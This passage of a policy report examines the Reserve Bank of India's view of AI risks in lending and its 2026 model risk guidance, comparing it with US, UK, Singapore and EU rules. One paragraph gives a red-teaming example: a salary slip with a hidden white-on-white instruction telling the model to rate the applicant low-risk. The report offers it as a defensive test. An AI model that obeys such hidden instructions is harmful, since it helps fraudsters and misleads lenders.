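Rao put dependence on outside suppliers first among his eight risks. A bank may buy a score from a company that runs its software on another firm's cloud and takes data from a third firm. If the data firm's records are out of date, the scores may be wrong at every bank that uses them, even though no bank has a contract with it. Rao warned that such weaknesses can build up unnoticed and spread quickly in a crisis. He listed concentration as a separate risk, citing the RBI's finding that a few companies dominate cloud and AI services. Some of them supply the model, the computers and the data together, which makes them harder to replace.

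His second risk, market correlation, can arise even when banks use different suppliers, because models trained on overlapping data may reach the same conclusions, including the same mistakes. Suppose each of three lenders wrongly refuses 10% of sound applicants. If their errors are independent, all three refuse only 0.1% of sound applicants (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). If they use the same model and data, they all refuse the same 10%.

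The same mechanism can destabilise markets. If similar models all mark down textile exporters after a bad quarter, lenders cut credit to them at the same time. Firms that could have refinanced then default, and the defaults appear to confirm the models' forecasts. A bank will not detect this risk by validating its own model, because the risk depends on which models other banks use. The committee's proposed register of AI systems across the sector would address this by letting regulators look for common models and suppliers. Rao's remarks were more limited. He said the coming rules on models would let the RBI collect data on the AI models that institutions use, and he urged institutions to diversify their dependencies.

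His other risks were cyberattacks, opaque or biased models, poor data, copyright claims over training material, and fraud using deepfakes and forged documents.

### His five responses and the promise of wider rules

Rao's five responses were governance, human oversight, data quality and security, research, and collaboration within the industry. For governance, he wanted institutions to invest in methods that give "clear, auditable reasons for loan decisions". Research would include building skills in-house to reduce reliance on a few providers. Collaboration could start with shared definitions and benchmarks. None of the five directly addressed the copyright risk he had raised.

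Rao said people should be responsible for decisions and AI should support their judgement without replacing it. Taken literally, that rules out fully automatic loan approval, which would limit the faster processing he had just praised. The committee would allow some systems to act alone on routine tasks, but it wanted human oversight of medium- and high-risk uses, so its position on loan decisions is close to his.

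Rao also announced that the RBI was widening the 2024 draft from credit models to all models. It would issue "overarching Model Risk Management Guidelines", with duties proportionate to an institution's scale and type. This addressed an obvious weakness of the draft, which made no allowance for size. He did not say when the guidelines would be issued or which duties would be lighter for small lenders.

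### Innovation and prudence

The committee put "Innovation over Restraint" among its principles, while Rao said that excitement about AI "should not overshadow prudent risk management". The two statements are compatible because the committee gave innovation priority over caution with the qualification "all other things being equal". Suppose a bank finds that a new model is as accurate, fair and secure as its old scorecard and would serve more people. The committee's principle favours the new model, and Rao's remark gives no reason to reject it. If the bank has not tested the model on the people it plans to serve, other things are not equal, and both the committee and Rao would want the tests done first.

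Rao and the committee differ over who deserves lighter treatment. Rao tied proportionality to the institution, while the committee also tied it to the purpose of the loan. For example, a very large bank might want to lend ₹50,000 each to a million first-time borrowers. Under the committee's proposal, it could seek relief from some validation because the loans are small and promote inclusion. It could not seek that relief under Rao's test, which depends on scale. The committee's basic safeguards narrow the difference, but the bank might still face quite different amounts of checking under the two approaches.

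Otherwise the two mostly differ in emphasis. The committee counted failure to adopt AI as a risk, but Rao did not include it among his eight. When discussing the committee's work, he mentioned its seven principles and its support for managing model risk, but not the fund, the sandbox or the leniency for first failures. He described the right attitude as "optimistic vigilance".

### Why the figures for AI use differ

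Rao said that more than three-quarters of banks had deployed AI chatbots, a much higher figure than the committee's 20.8%. Most of the difference is because Rao spoke of banks, whereas the committee's 612 institutions included many small co-operatives and non-bank lenders.

By a rough calculation, both can be right. India had about 96 commercial banks in 2024, excluding regional rural banks, according to the Reserve Bank of India's *Report on Trend and Progress of Banking in India 2023-24*. Three-quarters of those is 72, and the committee's 27% of non-bank lenders adds about 46. The total is 118, slightly below the 127 institutions in the survey. This assumes that the survey reached all 96 banks, which the committee did not state.

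Rao attributed the figure to RBI surveys in 2023 and 2024, but the text of the passage he cited, in that same banking report, gives no chatbot figure. It describes an October 2024 survey in which 45% of respondents used generative AI, for tasks such as summarising documents. His number resembles older figures, such as the one in The Hindu's *The rise of AI chatbots in India's banking sector*, which put the share of banks with chatbots at about 80%, citing the RBI's report for 2022–23. In any case, Rao's figure is poor evidence for his claim that AI had become part of decision-making, because a bank can have a chatbot that answers questions about opening hours and still leave every lending decision to its staff.

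### The RBI's other leaders in 2026

After Rao left, Deputy Governor Swaminathan J took up the same themes in a university speech in April 2026. Swaminathan heads supervision, according to Informist's *AI in Finance RBI Swaminathan flags opportunities risks of AI use*. Like Rao, he warned in *AI in finance* (Swaminathan, 2026) that shared models and suppliers could turn one institution's weakness into everyone's. He proposed judging AI by whether it advances inclusion, improves efficiency and strengthens trust. He also said innovation must remain "subordinate to integrity, fairness and accountability", a firmer ranking than anything in Rao's speech. He was more precise than Rao about explanations, saying that customers should get a clear reason for an important decision, managers should know a model's limits and assumptions, and supervisors should be confident that they can audit it.

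Governor Sanjay Malhotra sounded keener on adoption. In his August 2026 speech *Winning in the AI Era* (Malhotra, 2026), he told bankers that the RBI saw AI as a capability to harness "and not merely as a risk to be contained". He gave five reasons why banks could not stay out of AI and urged them to consider how to speed up adoption. Yet the seven risks he listed overlapped heavily with Rao's. Both warned about dependence on suppliers and about similar models amplifying market swings. Malhotra called the erosion of human judgement and accountability perhaps the most important of his seven risks.

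The overlap is good evidence that the RBI shared Rao's caution. It does not show that the three officials reached the same view independently, since they led the same central bank and drew on much of the same work. Malhotra described the RBI's approach as based on the committee's recommendations and the draft guidelines on models.

Malhotra also asked for more specific action than Rao had. He said banks should list every AI system they use, including those inside suppliers' products, and adopt board-approved policies. They should be able to explain decisions that materially affect customers, test systems before and after launch, and keep human oversight wherever an error could cause material harm. Their contracts with suppliers should include rights to audit and to an explanation, and a workable way to end the arrangement. Malhotra called these steps "immediate priorities", but a governor's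 speech creates no legal duty, and the RBI did not issue its guidance on models until almost four months later.

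## The 2026 guidance on models beside other regulators' rules

The guidance the RBI issued on 3 December 2026 covers every model a regulated entity uses, whether for lending, detecting fraud or answering customers. The provisions EconoTimes reported closely follow the draft of 24 June, which is much more detailed. The RBI gave the public a month to comment on that draft, according to its *RBI issues draft ‘Guidance on Regulatory Principles for Model Risk Management’* (2026). Comments went to its Operational Risk Group, whereas those on the 2024 draft had gone to its Credit Risk Group.

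The guidance also covers asset reconstruction companies, which buy and recover bad loans, and credit information companies, as Indian law calls credit bureaus. The 2024 draft left out both. Many lenders rely on a bureau's score. Under the guidance, that score now counts as the bureau's own model and as a third-party model for each lender that buys it, so the RBI expects both the bureau and the lenders to validate it.

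### Legal force

The guidance is wider than the 2024 draft but legally weaker. In the June text, the RBI used "should" for nearly all its expectations, cited no statutory powers and set no date for compliance. It said the text was intended "to assist" regulated entities and that its Directions, which are binding, prevail wherever the two conflict. For example, if a Direction required a bank's full board to approve a certain model, the bank could not rely on the guidance to let a committee approve it instead.

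Ignoring the guidance therefore doesn't in itself break a binding rule. But the RBI supervises these lenders, and its examiners are likely to judge them against the guidance when a model goes wrong. EconoTimes reported that further AI-specific requirements may follow, without a timetable, and these could be binding.

### What counts as a model

The RBI's June definition of a model has three parts: an input of data and assumptions, a method of processing them, and a result that the firm uses in its operations or decisions. The method can be statistical, financial or "cognitive", a word that extends the definition to AI. A tool with a material effect on decisions counts as a model even if the firm does not think of it as one.

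The RBI illustrated this with a loan-pricing spreadsheet. An employee enters the type of borrower, the length of the loan, the credit score and the value of the collateral, and the spreadsheet calculates a rate by applying a grid of interest rates and adding margins for risk. The spreadsheet is just a mathematical tool while nobody relies on it, but it becomes a model once the lender uses it to set what borrowers pay. The lender must then list it, give it a risk rating and validate it.

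The example makes sense because an error in a pricing grid can overcharge thousands of people even when no AI is involved. But a large bank may have thousands of spreadsheets that affect some decision, and the RBI did not say how large an effect is "material", so it is hard to know which ones to include. One bank might list 200 models while a similar bank lists 2,000.

### Risk tiers and the board

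Each firm sorts its models into risk tiers. In the June draft, the tier depends mainly on materiality, which includes the effect on consumers, and on complexity, which includes how hard the model is to explain. For AI, the firm also considers how much autonomy it gives the model. The tier determines how often and how thoroughly the firm validates the model, who approves it and how closely staff monitor it.

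The RBI warned firms not to let a low rating on one factor cancel a high rating on another. Suppose a bank rates each model's materiality and complexity from 1 to 5 and takes the average. A simple scorecard that decides most of its loans gets 5 for materiality and 1 for complexity, which averages to only 3. Using the higher of the two ratings would put the scorecard in the top tier. The RBI did not prescribe a formula, but it ruled out reducing a model's overall rating disproportionately in this way.

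As in the June draft, the final guidance requires the board's risk management committee to approve high-tier models and firms to review all tiers at least once a year. The June draft let firms delegate the approval of other models and set their own schedule for repeat validations, whereas the 2024 draft required annual validation of every credit model. A lender could, for example, validate its main credit score every six months and a minor forecasting tool every three years.

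Firms rate their own models, and a high rating brings extra work, so a manager who wants to launch a product quickly has a reason to call its model medium-risk. The June draft countered this with three layers of control: the model's owner, a separate team for model risk and validation, and internal audit. The committee also reviews reports on the tiers every year.

The RBI also addressed models that retrain themselves, which the 2024 draft had left unclear. Each firm would define a "material change", and any such change would require fresh validation and approval. For automatic updates, the firm would specify what the system may alter, justify allowing it and monitor the results more often. A lender might let a credit-scoring model adjust the weight it gives to income each week but not start using a new source of data. The 2026 draft did not address small changes that add up. Fifty weekly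 adjustments, each below the threshold for a material change, could produce a model quite unlike the one the committee approved.

### Models from suppliers

Under both the draft and the final guidance, a supplier's certificate does not replace the lender's own validation. The supplier has an interest in a favourable result, and its tests show at best that the model worked for the borrowers in the supplier's data, who may differ from the lender's borrowers.

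The June draft sets stricter requirements for the contract with the supplier than the 2024 draft did. The technical documents must now be "sufficient to validate the model", whereas before they had only to allow a reasonable understanding of it. The contract must also give the lender and the RBI audit rights, and provide for continuity and exit. The documents requirement is hard to reconcile with another clause, which lets lenders limit their use of an AI model when its supplier discloses too little. If a lender cannot get sufficient documents, its contract falls short of the first clause, but the second appears to let it keep using the model within limits.

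With AI services, the supplier can also change the model after the lender has validated it. A bank might spend two months testing a language model that runs on the supplier's computers, and the supplier could then replace it with a version that behaves differently. The June draft told firms to consider this risk for important third-party AI, along with their dependence on a small number of providers.

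The tiers partly address FinBox's complaint about the cost of compliance, since a lender can do less work on minor models. But under the draft, the board's committee gives third-party models enhanced oversight regardless of tier. A lean lender that buys all its models would therefore get less relief than a large bank that builds its own.

### Explanations, bias and false output

The RBI's June draft requires each firm to set thresholds for how explainable its AI models must be, with higher ones for models that drive important decisions or significantly affect customers. A firm can still use a model that cannot be fully explained if it compensates with stronger controls. It can validate the model more often, monitor it continuously, check its results against other evidence before using them, or restrict what the model does. For example, a bank might let an opaque model flag suspicious payments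 for an investigator but not freeze accounts.

This is a practical compromise, since some opaque models predict better than transparent ones. But frequent validation can show that a credit score is right about most people without telling a refused applicant why she was refused. The draft did not say who must be able to understand a model's results, and it did not require lenders to give refused applicants reasons.

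Firms would assess a model's fairness where it might treat some customers unfairly, then recalibrate or redesign it if necessary. The RBI left them to choose the measure of fairness, and that choice can decide the result. Suppose 20% of rural applicants and 10% of urban ones would default, and a perfect model refuses exactly those people. It approves 80% of rural applicants and 90% of urban ones, so it fails a test that requires equal approval rates. It passes a test that requires equal error rates, because it makes no errors in either group. Two lenders could therefore assess the same model's fairness and reach opposite conclusions.

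The RBI suggested that firms might reduce bias in complex models by using fewer inputs or by regularisation, a technique that penalises complexity during training. Either method may help if the model has picked up accidental patterns, but neither removes a bias that is present throughout the data.

For generative AI, the draft called for controls in the system or in the model's design to limit hallucination. For example, a bank could make its chatbot copy interest rates from the bank's product database instead of generating them. This would prevent invented rates, though the chatbot might still describe the product badly. The RBI also wanted firms to check that similar inputs do not produce unexplained differences in output. An easy test is to submit the same loan application twenty times and compare the summaries.

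Firms would also test how AI models respond to unusual inputs and deliberate attacks, using red-teaming or an equivalent method, especially where a model deals with customers or generates content. For example, a tester could upload a salary slip with an instruction to describe the applicant as low-risk, written in white text on a white background so that a loan officer would not see it. If the model followed the instruction, the bank would have found a flaw that a fraudster could exploit.

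### Customers and human control

The June draft would require a firm whose AI system deals directly with customers to tell them so, warn them of the system's limitations and let them switch to a person on request. It would not clearly entitle every customer affected by a model to know about it. For example, an applicant who fills in an ordinary form may never interact with the credit score that leads to her refusal. The right to speak to a person also doesn't include a right to have that person reconsider the decision. She could complain, because the RBI asked firms to handle grievances about customer-facing models, but that would be hard if she didn't know a model was involved.

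Another clause said that a firm "should not use any model that harms consumer", which is too broad to give much guidance. Every credit model sometimes refuses people who would have repaid, and every pricing model charges some borrowers more than others. The RBI presumably meant unfair or avoidable harm, but it did not specify which harms were prohibited.

The provisions on human control are stronger, and the final guidance kept them. According to EconoTimes, people must be able to intervene and to override, suspend or switch off a model, and they must review its output for anomalies. The guidance also covers decision fatigue and automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's answer too readily. Both are serious problems for a lender that relies on staff to approve a model's recommendations. A loan officer who reviews 200 files in an eight-hour day has under two and a half minutes for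 each, and will probably agree with the model nearly every time.

The June draft called for fallback arrangements, such as a backup model or manual processing, because an off switch is useful only if the business can run without the model. If a lender's software decides 10,000 applications a day and its staff can handle only 300, managers will hesitate to switch the software off even when they suspect a fault.

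### AI agents

One objection to the June draft was that it overlooked AI agents, systems that carry out actions such as moving money or altering records. The draft did not name them, but some of its clauses would still apply, since an agent's autonomy would push it into a higher risk tier and the firm would need a way to stop it.

But most of the draft assumes that a model produces a result, which a person or another system then uses. An agent may take dozens of steps before anyone reviews them. If a lender let an agent renegotiate overdue loans, the agent could send 5,000 borrowers far too generous an offer overnight. A manager could switch it off in the morning, but some borrowers would already have accepted. Rules for agents might limit the number of actions an agent can take, or their total value, before a person must approve more. EconoTimes reported no such provision in the final guidance.

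### How other jurisdictions approach the same problems

On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other US federal bank regulators replaced their 2011 guidance, known as SR 11-7, with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*. The Monetary Authority of Singapore issued final guidelines on AI risk on 7 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*. Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises banks' safety and soundness, has applied its own principles on model risk since May 2024. The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, is a general law on AI but singles out credit scoring.

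| | Legal force | Generative AI | Third-party models | Human oversight and customers' rights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | Guidance that yields to binding Directions | Covered | Lender validates, even if the supplier has certified the model | Override and off switch; notice of AI and access to a person (June draft) |
| United States | Guidance, not enforceable | Excluded | Bank arranges validation, inside or outside the bank | Expert challenge of models; no customers' rights |
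| United Kingdom | Supervisory expectations | Not named, but the definition of a model is broad | Bank checks that validation meets its own standards | A senior manager is responsible; customers' rights come from other law |
| Singapore | Guidelines that take effect in 2027 and 2028 | Covered | Controls on third-party AI (2025 proposal) | Controls on oversight and transparency (2025 proposal) |
| European Union | Binding law with fines | Covered, with separate duties for general-purpose models | Duties on suppliers as well as lenders | Human oversight and a right to an explanation |

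The American guidance is the weakest of the five. The regulators promised that failure to follow it "will not result in supervisory criticism", though they can still act if poor control of models leads to a breach of law or to unsafe practices. The RBI made no such promise in its draft. The American regulators also expect their guidance to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, while the RBI's covers even the smallest co-operative banks. Britain's PRA limits its principles to banks permitted to use their own models to calculate capital, which leaves out most small ones.

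The two countries would also treat the RBI's spreadsheet differently. The Federal Reserve and its fellow regulators exclude simple spreadsheet arithmetic and fixed rules with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them. A pricing grid that managers drew up from experience would probably fall outside the American guidance, however many loans it was used to price. The American approach saves banks a great deal of paperwork, though the RBI's is more likely to catch an error in a simple but important tool.

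The American regulators left out generative AI and AI agents because both are "novel and rapidly evolving". A machine-learning credit score is covered in both countries, but a language model that summarises loan applications is covered only in India. The American regulators still expect banks to control such systems, but left each bank to work out how. American Banker's *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* criticised them for this, particularly over agents. According to *Model Risk Management* (2026), from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, one of the three regulators, they planned to request information on how banks use AI, including generative AI and agents.

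Detailed rules on a fast-changing technology may soon be obsolete, which is a reason to wait. The RBI reduced that risk by leaving the thresholds to lenders. This makes its guidance vague, but it still gives Indian banks a list of dangers to test for. Singapore also acted rather than wait, with guidelines that cover all financial institutions and all forms of AI. Fintech News Singapore reported shortly before their release that they would include agents. Singapore's monetary authority first proposed a 12-month transition, according to Rahmat Lim's *MAS consults on proposed Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*. In the final version, firms have until October 2027 for the parts on oversight and risk management systems, and until October 2028 for controls over each system's life cycle.

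The Federal Reserve and the RBI agree that a bank needs to validate the models it buys, even if the supplier keeps its code secret. The RBI's June draft called for validation before deployment, whereas the American guidance lets a bank with an urgent need use a model before validating it, with limits or closer monitoring in the meantime. The PRA allows more reliance on suppliers than the RBI does. A British bank may accept a supplier's validation that meets the bank's own standards, but the bank must still validate its own use of the model.

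The EU's approach differs most, because the AI Act puts duties directly on the companies that supply credit-scoring systems. Before selling a system, they must document it, test it and design it so that people can oversee it. The RBI can impose requirements on these suppliers only through their contracts with lenders. Its insistence on validation by the lender would still be useful alongside a law like the AI Act, because a supplier's compliance would not show that a score suits a particular lender's customers.

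The Act also gives refused applicants the most protection. They can ask the lender for a clear explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. American applicants are also entitled to reasons, but under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, not the guidance on models. British customers get their rights over automated decisions mostly from data protection law. The EU's rules on credit scoring cover individuals but not companies, and exclude systems that detect fraud. They were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, to December 2027 at the latest.
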